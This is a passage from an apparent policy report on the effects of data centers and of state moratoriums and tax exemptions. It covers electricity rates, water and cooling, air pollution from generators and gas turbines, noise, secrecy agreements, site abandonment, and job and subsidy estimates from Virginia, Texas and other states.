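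The increase falls to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants next to the data centers, because less power has to travel over crowded lines. Location also matters. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 gigawatts of demand at Childress, in northwest Texas, would leave more than 500 times as much demand unmet as adding it in Houston.

These figures describe an extreme case. If only three-quarters of the announced demand materializes, the wholesale part of the increase drops from 1.12 cents to 0.76 cents. The last quarter therefore causes about a third of the wholesale increase, which suggests that slowing data center growth, without stopping it, could still help households.

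### Comparisons of states and utilities through 2024

Studies of actual prices show smaller effects and differ on whether data centers raise or lower prices. Simple comparisons between states can mislead because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap. Data centers would then appear to lower prices even if they had no effect.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses the length of highways planned in each state in 1947 to estimate how data centers affect electricity rates. Highway plans that old should not affect today's electricity prices directly, but they help predict where data centers are, probably because fiber-optic cables often follow major roads. The paper finds that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%, and estimates that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 reduced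 the average household's rates by 6%.

They attribute the result to spreading fixed costs and to new power plants, which often cost less per kilowatt-hour than the existing mix. They also warn that limits on new supply could reverse the effect. Watten works for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities help fund.

The method has another weakness when states share a grid. If a data center in Ohio raises the capacity price across PJM, households in New Jersey pay more too, so a comparison of the two states shows no difference. Watten and colleagues tried to measure effects on neighboring states, but their result was inconclusive.

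*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared utilities instead of states and found the opposite. Between 2010 and 2024, the arrival of data centers raised residential rates by 2.1% and average rates for all customers by 2.7%. The increase in average rates was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, which earn a return on what they build. The increase was smaller at utilities that made better use of their grids, as the example above suggests.

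Other research has not settled the disagreement. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with faster growth in electricity use generally had smaller price increases from 2019 to 2024. However, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consulting firm E3, notes that PJM was an exception. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) looked for price increases near data centers and found evidence that was "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude." Regulators usually set the same residential rates throughout a utility's territory, so people who live near a data center may pay no more than customers farther away.

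Nearly all this evidence predates the jump in PJM's capacity price, which took effect in June 2025. Electricity rates nationwide rose 2.6% faster than inflation that year, Utility Dive reported. Prices in Virginia and Texas had been falling after adjusting for inflation, but they rose in 2025. Data centers are one possible cause, but utilities are also replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage. In California, wildfire costs alone add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

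### What a halt or a tax repeal does to bills

A state that halts data center construction avoids paying for some new power lines and plants, and reduces the risk that customers will have to pay for abandoned projects. But the halt may have little effect on wholesale prices, because data centers could move elsewhere in the same regional market, as JLARC warned about Virginia and PJM.

New York's halt is more likely to affect electricity prices than a moratorium in Maine because New York has its own wholesale market, although it also trades power with its neighbors. Maine shares a grid with the rest of New England, so a moratorium there would protect its ratepayers less if the projects moved to New Hampshire.

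Building a power plant also takes much longer than a pause of a year or so. A pause can help if the state uses the time to change who pays. Delaware, for example, has stopped connecting new users above 25 MW while it writes a separate rate for them, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

A halt can also cost ratepayers money where the grid has spare capacity. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite a study of the California utility PG&E, whose grid runs at about 45% of its capacity. The study estimated that each gigawatt of data centers could lower household bills by 1% to 2% if the companies paid for their own grid upgrades.

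Ending a tax break is a weaker way to lower electricity bills than pausing construction, because it can lower them only if it leads companies to build less or to build on another grid. The state could spend the extra tax revenue on bill relief, though Virginia did not do so with its electricity tax.

### Separate rates and new power supplies

A separate rate class for data centers deals more directly with grid costs. Oregon law requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries. JLARC suggested a separate class for Dominion but said regulators would also have to assign data centers more of the fixed costs and perhaps adjust rates more often. Under Dominion's two-year schedule, households can keep paying an outdated share of costs while data center demand grows.

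Even a well-designed rate may not protect households from higher wholesale prices. In the Texas model, leaving data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs raised the household price increase by 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour, from 1.64 to 1.87 cents. Building gas plants beside the data centers lowered the increase by 0.72 cents, about three times as much.

In March 2026, the White House issued the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary assurance that data centers will not raise consumers' electricity bills. Seven large technology companies signed it. Bernard credits the pledge with making it politically safer for Republicans in Congress to support limits on the industry. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that the economic evidence supports the assurance, citing the study by Watten and colleagues. But that study covers the years before PJM's capacity prices jumped,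 and PJM now has the kind of supply limits that Watten and colleagues warned about.

A data center that pays its own electricity bill in full can still raise the auction price that everyone else pays. To prevent that in PJM, data center companies would have to add enough new supply to meet their demand, or use less power when supply is short. JLARC's consultant estimated that batteries or backup generators covering 10% of Virginia data centers' load in an emergency would be worth 2,000 to 2,400 MW to the grid. When JLARC published its study, no data center company in Virginia was taking part in a program to cut demand at peak times.

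New York's proposed grid fund would also make data centers pay toward new supply. In July 2026, PJM's board announced a plan to buy 6.8 gigawatts of capacity and offer new plants a fixed price for 15 years. The plan would also let large users connect before there is enough supply for them, provided they lose power first in a shortage.

States will influence who pays for the new plants. PJM plans to divide the cost among areas based on how much it expects each area's peak demand to grow between 2026 and 2028. State regulators and utilities can then assign an area's share to its new data centers. If they do not create a way to do this, PJM's default method may spread the cost among all customers. PJM scheduled the results of the purchase for December 2026.

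## The arguments from water, air pollution, noise and secrecy

New York's order pausing data centers responds to concerns about water, air quality and noise as well as electricity bills, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. In 2024, Virginia's JLARC called data centers' water use "currently sustainable" and their use of backup generators "minimal." The industry's general reply to complaints, in the Data Center Coalition's *JLARC Statement*, is that many local, state and federal agencies already regulate these effects. Later evidence from places with less water and from a site with its own gas turbines is less reassuring.

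### Evaporative cooling and its alternatives

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes how a typical large data center gets rid of its heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the servers, a loop of chilled water takes it out of the server hall, and a third loop releases it outdoors, often through a cooling tower that sprays warm water through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, so the data center has to keep replacing it.

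A dry cooler works much like a car radiator and evaporates no water, but it needs more electricity in hot weather. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaporative cooling lowers summer peak electricity demand at a technology company's new Louisiana data centers by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling. Google defends water cooling on these grounds, saying it reduces a data center's energy use by about 10% in some regions, according to WaterWorld's *Google expands water stewardship efforts as data center growth increases pressure*.

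"Closed-loop" cooling can still evaporate water. The liquid that circulates past the servers may stay in sealed pipes while a separate outdoor loop runs to a cooling tower, where water evaporates. A town that wants to know how much water a project will use therefore has to ask about the outdoor loop.

Dry cooling can also shift water use to power plants, many of which evaporate water too. Those plants may be in a different watershed, according to *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026). The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts data centers' own consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate that generating their electricity consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023. Such totals are rough. Masanet found that differences in study design alone could change an estimate for the United States about 24-fold.

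Some hybrid systems avoid much of the trade-off. In a two-year trial described in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), one such system cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 liters per kilowatt-hour with no loss of energy efficiency. For servers that draw a constant 100 MW, that would reduce annual water use from about 294 million gallons to 162 million.

### Why water shortages are local

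JLARC found that most data center buildings in Virginia used no more water in 2023 than an average large office building, which uses 6.7 million gallons a year. Eleven buildings used more than 50 million gallons each, and one used 243 million. The whole industry used about 2.1 billion gallons, more than a third of which was treated wastewater. That was less than 0.5% of the water withdrawn in the state, but at one of the six utilities JLARC reviewed, data centers used 21% of the water.

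Yearly totals also don't show how much water data centers need on the hottest days. Han and colleagues found that a data center's peak daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. A water utility has to build enough pipes and treatment plants for that peak, even if it lasts only a few days. If data centers keep using water at the 2024 rate, they could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, compared with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day. Over the whole year, though, data centers would take only about 1% of the water that US public systems withdraw.

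Some communities cannot supply the water that data centers need. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the county's water authority said "we just don't have the water." A data center in Indiana may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when a water project costing more than $1 billion is due to finish. Utilities can send electricity across several states, but moving water that far is rarely practical.

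The Water Foundation, which supports moratoriums as one response, says two-thirds of data center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress. A shortage would matter most in those areas, but a dry-cooled data center there may use very little water.

The clearest challenge to JLARC's finding is a state study of groundwater in eastern Virginia, which the governor's office released in July 2026. The study concluded that a data center with evaporative cooling was unlikely to find a reliable supply anywhere in the region, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (2026). All Virginia News' *Virginia Study Finds Hyperscale Data Centers Would Fail Groundwater Permit Criteria* (2026) reported that a hyperscale site needing 3 million gallons a day would fail the state's permit criteria in nearly all of the region.

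The two findings are compatible. JLARC looked at existing data centers, most of which buy water from utilities, and warned that some places in groundwater management areas had little water to spare. The new study tested a hypothetical site that pumps its own water. It did not attribute the region's shortage to data centers, and Bonds (2026), in *The main lesson from DEQ's groundwater report*, notes that two paper mills account for 43% of reported groundwater use. His figures imply that reported use in the region totals about 67 million gallons a day, so one such data center would add about 4%.

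| Water user | Gallons per day | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average large office building | 18,000 | Average use | JLARC |
| Thirstiest data center building JLARC found, 2023 | 666,000 | Average use | JLARC |
| Hyperscale site in Virginia's groundwater study | 3 million | Assumed need | All Virginia News |
| Proposed data center in Newton County, Georgia | 6 million | Capacity requested | Han and colleagues |
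| Data center in Indiana | 8 million | Capacity allocated | Han and colleagues |
| Paper mill in Franklin, Virginia, 2024 | 15.3 million | Average use | Bonds |

A statewide halt applies equally to a dry-cooled project beside a large river and an evaporatively cooled one in a county that is running short of water. Officials can treat the two differently through withdrawal permits and local limits, if they know how much water a project needs. JLARC found that Virginia's local governments were unsure whether they could ask for this information, and recommended a law explicitly allowing them to. It also cautioned that strict water limits could push companies toward cooling that uses more energy. Virginia's 2026 budget limits cooling water only in areas at risk of shortage. A halt is more useful where a state does not yet know whether its permits are adequate. New York is using part of its pause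 to find out.

Companies also cite their spending on water. Google says it has committed more than $500 million to water infrastructure in communities where it operates or plans to build. Its *2026 Environmental Report* says that its conservation projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, about 78% of the freshwater it consumed. New pipes and treatment plants can help with a peak-day shortage. Replenishment helps a particular town only if the project is in the same watershed, and even then it may not add capacity on peak days.

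### Backup generators and gas turbines

Nearly all data centers keep diesel generators for power failures, and the median site in Virginia has 35. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. But the generators seldom run. Operators typically test them for 10 to 30 minutes each month and for up to four hours once a year. Most operators told JLARC that they had no more than two minor outages per site in two years. In 2023 the industry emitted only 7% of what its permits allowed, and its generators produced less than 4% of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides.

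JLARC's reassurance applies to normal operation across a region. If a blackout lasted long enough for every data center in Northern Virginia to reach its permit limit, the data centers would emit more than 9,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, about half of what all sources there emit in a year. JLARC was also less sure about the air right next to a large group of generators, because monitors do not measure it well. Virginia's environmental agency has begun a three-year study. Cleaner generators or exhaust controls could cut emissions by up to 90%, and JLARC suggested making them a condition of the sales tax exemption for new sites in Northern Virginia.

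On-site gas turbines are a different problem because they can run every day. Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, so some companies build their own power supply. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest known dispute, over the turbines at xAI's Colossus 2 data center in Southaven, Mississippi, near Memphis. By July 2026 the turbines could produce about 1.8 gigawatts.

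Qiang and colleagues used two satellites to compare nitrogen dioxide near the turbines with levels farther away, then compared the difference with the same measure in the two previous years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide above the site rose by about half. The increase was the most unusual among 656 urban locations, and it grew as the company added turbines. It also extended downwind. About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Of these, 76% are Black, and two-thirds live across the state line in Tennessee.

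Satellites measure pollution in the whole column of air, including air well above the ground, and the nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is about 25 kilometers away. Qiang and colleagues calculated the turbines' emissions and used an air quality model to estimate the resulting early deaths at about 4.4 a year, or 8.5 based on a more recent study of how particles affect health. Neither estimate includes deaths from ozone or from particles the turbines emit directly.

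Nearly all of the estimated harm comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Mississippi let the turbines run without the usual permits because it classed them as temporary, mobile equipment, but it required this system for a permanent power plant on the same site. Qiang and colleagues found that on a new turbine the system prevents damage worth about 1.5 times its cost over 30 years. The system costs more than the damage it prevents if one counts only a single temporary stay, or only the damage inside Mississippi, where fewer than a fifth of the deaths would occur. The state therefore has little financial reason to require it.

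The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued over the turbines in April 2026. xAI argues that they are mobile sources and need no air permit, but a federal judge rejected this on October 30 and let the case proceed, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The NAACP alleges emissions of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, over twice what Qiang and colleagues estimated from the turbines' operation in spring and summer.

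A halt on state permits, like New York's, might not have stopped these turbines, since Mississippi had decided that they did not need permits. Emission limits on any turbine powering a data center, however long it stays, would address the pollution directly. Because most of the damage crosses state lines, the federal government has more reason than Mississippi to set those limits. A halt on grid connections, like the one in Texas, could make air pollution worse if companies respond by generating their own power.

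### Noise and sites near homes

Cooling equipment can produce a constant hum. At Virginia data centers that had drawn complaints, JLARC found noise levels of 40 to 59 decibels, usually below the legal limits of 55 or 60 in the counties with the most data centers. Noise at that level is too quiet to damage hearing, but residents told JLARC about migraines and lost sleep, and some avoided their own yards. Because JLARC interviewed people who had complained, their accounts show that the noise can be a serious nuisance, but not how often it makes people ill.

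Whether a site draws complaints depends in large part on its distance from homes. More than 60% of Virginia's data centers are over 500 feet from land zoned for homes, and only about 10% of sites appear to have caused noise problems. But 29% are within 200 feet, and developers are moving closer to neighborhoods as they run out of suitable land. Construction also affects neighbors, and can last seven years on a large campus. JLARC found no evidence that data centers had lowered nearby home values, although it noted that buyers in Northern Virginia had few homes to choose from.

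Local governments allowed many of these sites, some by not classifying data centers as industrial and others by rezoning land beside homes. Where zoning allows data centers "by right," a county cannot add conditions to a project after the developer applies. Ordinary noise laws are a poor remedy, because legislators wrote them for parties and barking dogs and set the maximum fine at $500. The standard decibel scale also gives less weight to low-pitched sound, which makes up much of the noise neighbors hear.

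JLARC recommended letting local governments require sound studies before construction and set limits for low-frequency noise in their zoning rules. Some companies already do such studies. Owners have also reduced noise after complaints, but slowly. Residents of Brook Haven, in Loudoun County, complained in 2021, and the attempted fix was not finished until November 2023. A construction halt does not reduce noise from existing data centers. It can keep new ones away from homes only if local governments use the time to change their zoning, which they could do without a halt. Virginia's planned noise standard will carry much larger fines.

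### Nondisclosure agreements

Before sharing its plans, a developer may ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement can keep the company's name, or the amount of power and water it wants, secret while officials negotiate. Companies say this information would help competitors. Critics object that residents may learn the details only when the project is nearly settled, and that officials who have signed cannot easily answer residents' questions.

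Secrecy can affect a decision even without a signed agreement, as it has in Virginia. JLARC found that developers were reluctant to provide water estimates because they considered them proprietary, and that in some cases planners and the local water utility did not share information before a project was approved. State Senator Danica Roem objected to withholding water demand figures as proprietary, according to Henrico Citizen's *Legislative report development of data centers could triple energy demands if unconstrained*. The state kept its groundwater study from the public for more than six months and refused a records request from the Associated Press. Senator Richard Stuart, whose bill had required the study, could not get a copy either. The governor's office blamed a backlog from the previous administration.

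Several of the 2026 bills that Bernard reviewed would ban or limit nondisclosure agreements between developers and public officials. Massachusetts has already banned them at its state agencies, and the governors of Illinois and Washington also want bans. A ban lets officials talk about what they know, but a state also needs a disclosure rule, like the one in New York's unsigned bill, to make companies give them information. A construction halt does not itself ban these agreements or require disclosure, so companies can keep negotiating in private while it lasts.

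### Abandoned sites

A town that approves a data center also risks the company leaving. The town could then be left with a huge empty building, generators, fuel tanks and a substation, and no one to pay for removing them. So far this is mostly a fear, since many of the largest sites are new or unbuilt. The concern is reasonable because the industry depends on few companies.

Some of the bills Bernard describes would require data centers to provide a financial guarantee, such as a bond, for restoring the site. With a bond, the developer pays a fee to an insurer, which covers the cost of clearing the site, say $20 million, if the developer fails to do the work. The state or town has to require the bond before construction, while it can still refuse a permit, and raise the amount as the site grows. Other bills would require electric utilities to collect guarantees, which protect ratepayers from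 paying for unused power lines but do not cover cleaning up the land.

The industry can reasonably answer that a company with billions of dollars invested in a site has a strong incentive to keep using it or sell it. That makes abandonment less likely, but it should also make a guarantee cheap for a financially sound company. A halt on construction only postpones the risk of abandonment, and could increase that risk if it stops projects halfway, as Maine's vetoed bill might have done.

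## How many jobs data centers bring

Governor Janet Mills expected at least 100 permanent data center jobs in Jay, Maine, while the claimed statewide totals are 74,000 in Virginia and 103,000 in Texas. The statewide totals cover the whole industry, and almost half of the jobs in Virginia's total are held by people who neither build data centers nor work in them.

### Construction crews and permanent staff

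"Data center jobs" can mean four kinds of work. Construction crews put up the building and install its equipment. Permanent staff run the site once it opens. Suppliers, such as companies that make concrete or service generators, provide what economists call "indirect" jobs. "Induced" jobs, such as those in restaurants and shops, depend on all these workers spending their wages.

Company representatives told JLARC that about 1,500 people work on a data center at the busiest point of construction. Once construction ends, a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contract workers.

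Comparing 1,500 construction workers at the peak with 50 permanent workers exaggerates the difference, because the construction jobs end. If a building takes 15 months to finish and the crew averages half its peak size, construction provides about 940 years of full-time work, as much as 50 permanent workers provide in 19 years.

For the whole state, JLARC estimated an annual average of 74,000 jobs, most of them from construction. The direct jobs in this table come from *Primary documents*, an online summary of the study:

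| JLARC's estimate for Virginia | Direct jobs | Other jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 35,000 | 24,000 | 59,000 |
| Operations | 4,400 | 10,600 | 15,000 |
| Total | 39,400 | 34,600 | 74,000 |

Virginia has so many construction jobs because developers keep starting new buildings as crews finish earlier ones. If construction fell by half and operations did not change, the total number of jobs would drop to 44,500. If construction stopped, only 15,000 would remain. Permanent jobs could not replace the lost construction jobs. At 50 permanent jobs per building, replacing 10,000 construction jobs would take 200 new data centers, and the whole state had about 340 in 2024, according to George Mason University (2026).

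Construction workers would therefore lose the most from a moratorium, and soon. Some of the work would come back if the moratorium only delayed projects. JLARC expected the benefits from current and planned data centers to slow in later years.

The number of permanent workers is uncertain. JLARC's average is 4,400, though it may cover years when the industry was smaller. Operators told the state they had 7,955 in fiscal 2024, while a trade group's figure for 2023 was 12,140. Fifty workers in each of 340 buildings would make 17,000. Operators may be reporting only their own employees, since excluding the half who are contract workers would reduce 17,000 to 8,500, close to the 7,955 they reported.

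The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) gives 501,000 data center workers nationwide in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. The count appears to cover the whole data processing and hosting industry, which includes people who work in ordinary offices.

### How a model produces the other jobs

Nobody directly counts the jobs that data centers support at suppliers and restaurants, so JLARC estimated them with IMPLAN, a widely used "input-output" model. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that an analyst using such a model starts with a project's spending, estimates how much stays in the area, and multiplies that amount by the number of jobs each industry supports per dollar.

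Suppose a developer pays builders in a state $100 million, and construction there supports five jobs per $1 million:

- The builders employ 500 people: $100 million × 5 jobs per million.
- They buy $30 million of goods and services from suppliers in the state, which support four jobs per $1 million. That adds 120 indirect jobs.
- Workers in both groups spend $25 million at local businesses, which support eight jobs per $1 million. That adds 200 induced jobs.

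The total is 820 jobs, or 1.64 for each person on the construction site. JLARC's construction figures work out to 1.69. (A real model also follows the money further, to the suppliers' own suppliers.)

The estimated job total depends heavily on the multiplier, the number of other jobs that each data center job supports. The technology trade group NVTC reported a multiplier of 3.5 for Virginia in 2023, according to Jotup's *Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output*. A later NVTC report puts it at "more than two." Because 12,140 people work in the data centers, lowering the multiplier by one lowers the estimated total by 12,140 jobs.

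Virginia's report uses a multiplier of about 2.4, meaning 2.4 additional jobs for each job that data center operators reported. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation, the 2025 version of the IMPLAN economic model groups data centers with five other industries, so the state had to adjust it. Analysts assumed that electricity makes up 40% of a data center's purchases and that payroll makes up 15% of its spending. They added 22,107 jobs to the 9,395 that operators had reported for fiscal 2025.

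The model's main problem is that it cannot show what would have happened without the data center, and a better multiplier would not fix this. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to wire a data center, the model counts a new job, even if the hospital can't find a replacement. The economist Michael Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that this method treats every job opening at a data center as an additional job for the region. The model also assumes the investment will happen, so it cannot show whether the company would have come without a tax break.

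Even so, the total of 74,000 jobs has become a standard argument for the industry. The Data Center Coalition cites it, and the head of Virginia's economic development agency cited it when he responded to JLARC's findings on the cost of the exemption, according to Virginia Business.

### Counties with and without data centers

Economists can better estimate how many jobs data centers add by comparing counties that got one with counties that did not. But companies choose places with power, fiber-optic cables and growing economies. Bahar and Wright found that counties with data centers had been growing faster than others before the first one arrived, and that a simple comparison would overstate the effect on jobs by a factor of three.

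Hicks compared employment in Texas's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024, before and after data centers opened. He found about 195 more jobs in nonresidential building construction for each data center, but no statistically significant increase in the industries that run them. His estimate for data processing was 153 jobs, with so much uncertainty that the true effect could be zero.

Hicks goes further than his results allow when he concludes that data centers create no net jobs. His test could not distinguish 153 jobs from zero, so it could easily miss the 50 people who work in a typical building. He also could not use his main method for total employment, because employment in the counties that got data centers was already following a different trend from that in other counties. But he has a plausible explanation for why new jobs might not add to the total. Since 2010, the country has gained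 256,000 jobs in data processing and lost 294,000 in wired telecommunications, and some of the same people may be doing similar work under a new industry code.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, found clearer gains. They tracked counties before and after their first data center opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Employment rose 0.9% in the first three years and about 3.5% in the longer term. It rose 4.1% in metropolitan counties, while the effects on jobs and wages in less populous counties were negligible.

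Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* attributes the difference to local suppliers. A rural data center often has fewer than 100 permanent workers and brings in many specialized services from outside the county, so less of its spending reaches local businesses. Yue and Zeng did find a small drop in rural unemployment, but their results are still discouraging for places like Jay, which hope a data center can replace a mill.

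The metropolitan estimate is hard to explain by one data center's staff. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 4.1% gain is 4,100 jobs. At JLARC's ratio of total to direct operations jobs, a data center with 50 permanent workers would account for about 170 of them. Some of the rest may come from construction and from more data centers arriving later, since Yue and Zeng found larger gains in counties that attracted several within five years. But some may be growth that would have happened anyway.

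Bahar and Wright's results in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (May 2026) changed a great deal when they tried to deal with this problem. They studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024, and compared each one with a weighted mix of other counties that had followed the same employment trend beforehand. Total private employment rose by 4% to 5%, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, and wages rose by about 3%.

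Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* doubles the researchers' earlier sample to about 1,500 data centers. It compares places where companies built data centers with places where companies canceled one of 52 announced projects. This is a better comparison because developers had wanted to build in both. According to the paper, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications over the first decade, but wages did not change. In a typical county, the increases amount to only 100 to 200 jobs.

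The new estimate is more comparable to the earlier estimate of 500 jobs in the information sector than to the 4,400, which covered every private industry. The new method also has weaknesses. It relies on only 52 cancellations, and a company may cancel a project because the local economy has changed.

Telecommunications jobs increased around hyperscale sites but not around colocation centers, whose tenants may have no staff nearby. In *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, a companion paper based on the earlier results, Bahar and Wright (2026) attribute the data processing jobs to the operator's own staff, which suggests that few similar companies move in nearby.

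Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to remove the effect of companies' choices. They predicted where data centers would grow from two factors companies could not have influenced. One was a county's distance from old long-haul fiber lines, combined with the industry's growth in China. The other was the county's share of the country's urban, college-educated population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth in the rest of the world. When a county's data center revenue grew about 2.7-fold, its total employment rose by 3.9% between 1995 and 2020.

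However, the increase shrank to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant when Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state. Counties with many college graduates in 1980 may also have grown for reasons unrelated to data centers. They have since replaced both measures with ones based on terrain and access to fiber lines, which do not predict how counties were doing before the data center boom. They still find gains in total employment, construction and wages.

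| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Texas counties, 2000–2024 | About 195 in building construction per data center; no significant gain in data processing | Not estimated |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data center, against similar counties | Up 0.9% in three years, about 3.5% later | Up 1.1%, later 5% |
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | 93 counties against a weighted mix of others | Up 4% to 5% | Up about 3% |
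| Bahar and Wright, revised (Brookings) | Completed projects against 52 canceled ones | 100 to 200 in a typical county | No change |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May 2026 | About 3,130 counties, 1995–2020 | Up 3.9% when revenue grows 2.7-fold | Total wages up 5.9% |

The evidence on pay is weaker than it looks in the table. Alvarez and colleagues measured total wages in a county, and the number of tax returns also rose by 5.9%, so the county probably had more earners, each making about as much as before. Bahar and Wright's wage increase disappeared in their revision, so only Yue and Zeng still find a clear increase in pay.

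It seems reasonable to expect a few hundred jobs in a typical county and more in a metropolitan area that attracts several data centers. These studies include few of the largest AI sites because Alvarez and colleagues' estimates stop in 2020 and the data from Hicks and from Bahar and Wright stop in 2024.

### Whether companies create the jobs they promise

Texas provides the best information on whether companies create the jobs they promise. To keep its sales tax exemption, a company there must create at least 20 well-paid jobs, or 40 at a larger site. By July 2026 the state had certified 138 data centers but audited only 20, and it found that six of those had broken the terms, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). At least four of the six had not created the required jobs. Another had built too small a data center, and one reported that its power agreement had fallen through.

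KTTZ (2026) reported that Brad Reynolds, the state's chief revenue estimator, told senators that being unable to justify "even 20 people" shows how few jobs the industry creates. One company had to repay nearly $5.6 million after it gave up its certification.

Six out of 20 is a high failure rate, but the rate may not be the same for the other 118. Companies have five years to meet the requirements, so the sites Texas has checked are probably older and smaller than those opening now. Some of the audits were also still in progress. The state relies on companies to certify their own compliance, according to Red River Radio (2026), and it approved 59 of the certifications in 2026. Those companies can buy equipment tax-free now and have until about 2031 to hire 20 people.

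The 56 operators that used Virginia's tax exemption in fiscal 2025 had an average of about 168 workers, above the state's usual minimum of 50 jobs. The average doesn't show whether every operator complied, because some may have fallen short and a large operator may have several agreements, each with its own minimum. Outsiders cannot check because Virginia law forbids publishing figures that could identify a company.

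In a summary reproduced by beSpacific, Good Jobs First calls the lack of information about what communities get in return "shocking." Without both the promised and actual job counts for each project, nobody can tell how often companies miss or beat their targets.

Companies do publicize some job numbers. Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, had more than 1,300 workers at the peak of construction and now has more than 300 permanent ones, according to a caption in Bahar and Wright's article in the trade magazine Site Selection. The campus cost more than $2.5 billion, and its permanent staff is six times JLARC's figure for a typical data center.

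### What a subsidy of $1 million per job means

Critics often measure a tax break by its cost per permanent job. Good Jobs First calculated about $1.4 million per job in Illinois, where companies had invested $5.4 billion and created 339 jobs, according to AIER's *Plan of Record*. The same document cites the economist Timothy Bartik's estimate that business tax incentives typically cost $200,000 for each job they actually create. The true gap could be wider, because the Illinois figure includes any jobs that would have come without the tax break.

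The cost per job is high because a sales tax exemption grows with a company's purchases, and companies buy a lot of equipment for each person who works in a data center. In Loudoun County, a company saves $60 million on $1 billion of servers, or $1.2 million per job if the building has 50 workers. If replacement servers bring the savings to $300 million by 2045, that rises to $6 million per job.

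Tax savings per job can be even higher for larger AI projects. *Artificial Jobs* (2026), from Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against the industry, notes that the AI company Anthropic announced $50 billion of data center investment with 800 permanent jobs. If two-thirds of that money went to equipment exempt from a 6% sales tax, the savings would be $2 billion, or $2.5 million per job.

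The result also depends on which jobs one counts. Virginia's operators saved $1,941 million in fiscal 2025:

| Jobs counted in Virginia | Number | Tax savings per job, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net new permanent jobs that year | 1,610 | $1.2 million |
| All permanent jobs operators reported | 9,395 | $207,000 |
| Permanent jobs plus those from the state's model | 31,502 | $62,000 |
| JLARC's total, including construction | 74,000 | $26,000 |

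The $1.2 million figure overstates the cost of one year's new jobs because existing data centers also used the exemption to buy equipment. The state and its local governments gave up $207,000 for each permanent worker in a single year, and they will lose further revenue the next year. The $26,000 figure holds only if every job in JLARC's model is additional.

The industry argues that counting only permanent staff misses most of the benefit. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Texas senators that the exemption encourages companies to keep reinvesting, which creates wider economic activity. He cited a study by the accounting firm PwC, commissioned by the coalition, that found data centers directly supported more than 103,000 Texas jobs in 2024. The Texas Tribune counted 335 operating data centers in the state, which works out to about 300 jobs each, so the PwC figure probably includes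 construction workers or the wider data processing industry.

Construction unions have a stronger case for counting temporary jobs, because an electrician's career is largely a series of them, and a region that keeps building data centers can employ the same crews for years. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that most construction spending probably stays in the state because much of it goes to businesses there.

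The county studies partly support the unions. Hicks found more jobs in nonresidential building, and Alvarez and colleagues' May estimates show the largest gains in construction jobs in the early years. But Hicks found no significant increase in total construction employment, so some crews may have moved from building houses or power lines.

Construction jobs are also a stronger reason for a tax break on a new building than for one on replacement servers, like the one Washington State ended. Replacing servers provides some work, but it takes far fewer people than the 1,500 who put up the building.

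## Whether tax breaks decide where data centers are built

Some companies that use a data center tax exemption would have built in the same state without it. Economists use the term "but-for share" for the share of investment that happened only because of the tax break. Official estimates of this share for data center exemptions range from 30% to 90%, and the 90% figures come from one 2019 study by Virginia's JLARC.

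### What the but-for share changes

The share determines how many jobs a state can credit to its exemption:

jobs caused = jobs observed × but-for share

*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia review for the state auditor, estimated that building data centers supported 28,350 jobs in Georgia in 2025 and running them supported 5,471, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. The review attributed 30% of this activity to the state's sales tax exemption. The auditor's summary, also titled *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, 2025), therefore attributes 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 operations jobs to the exemption. By these estimates, the other 23,675 jobs would have existed without it.

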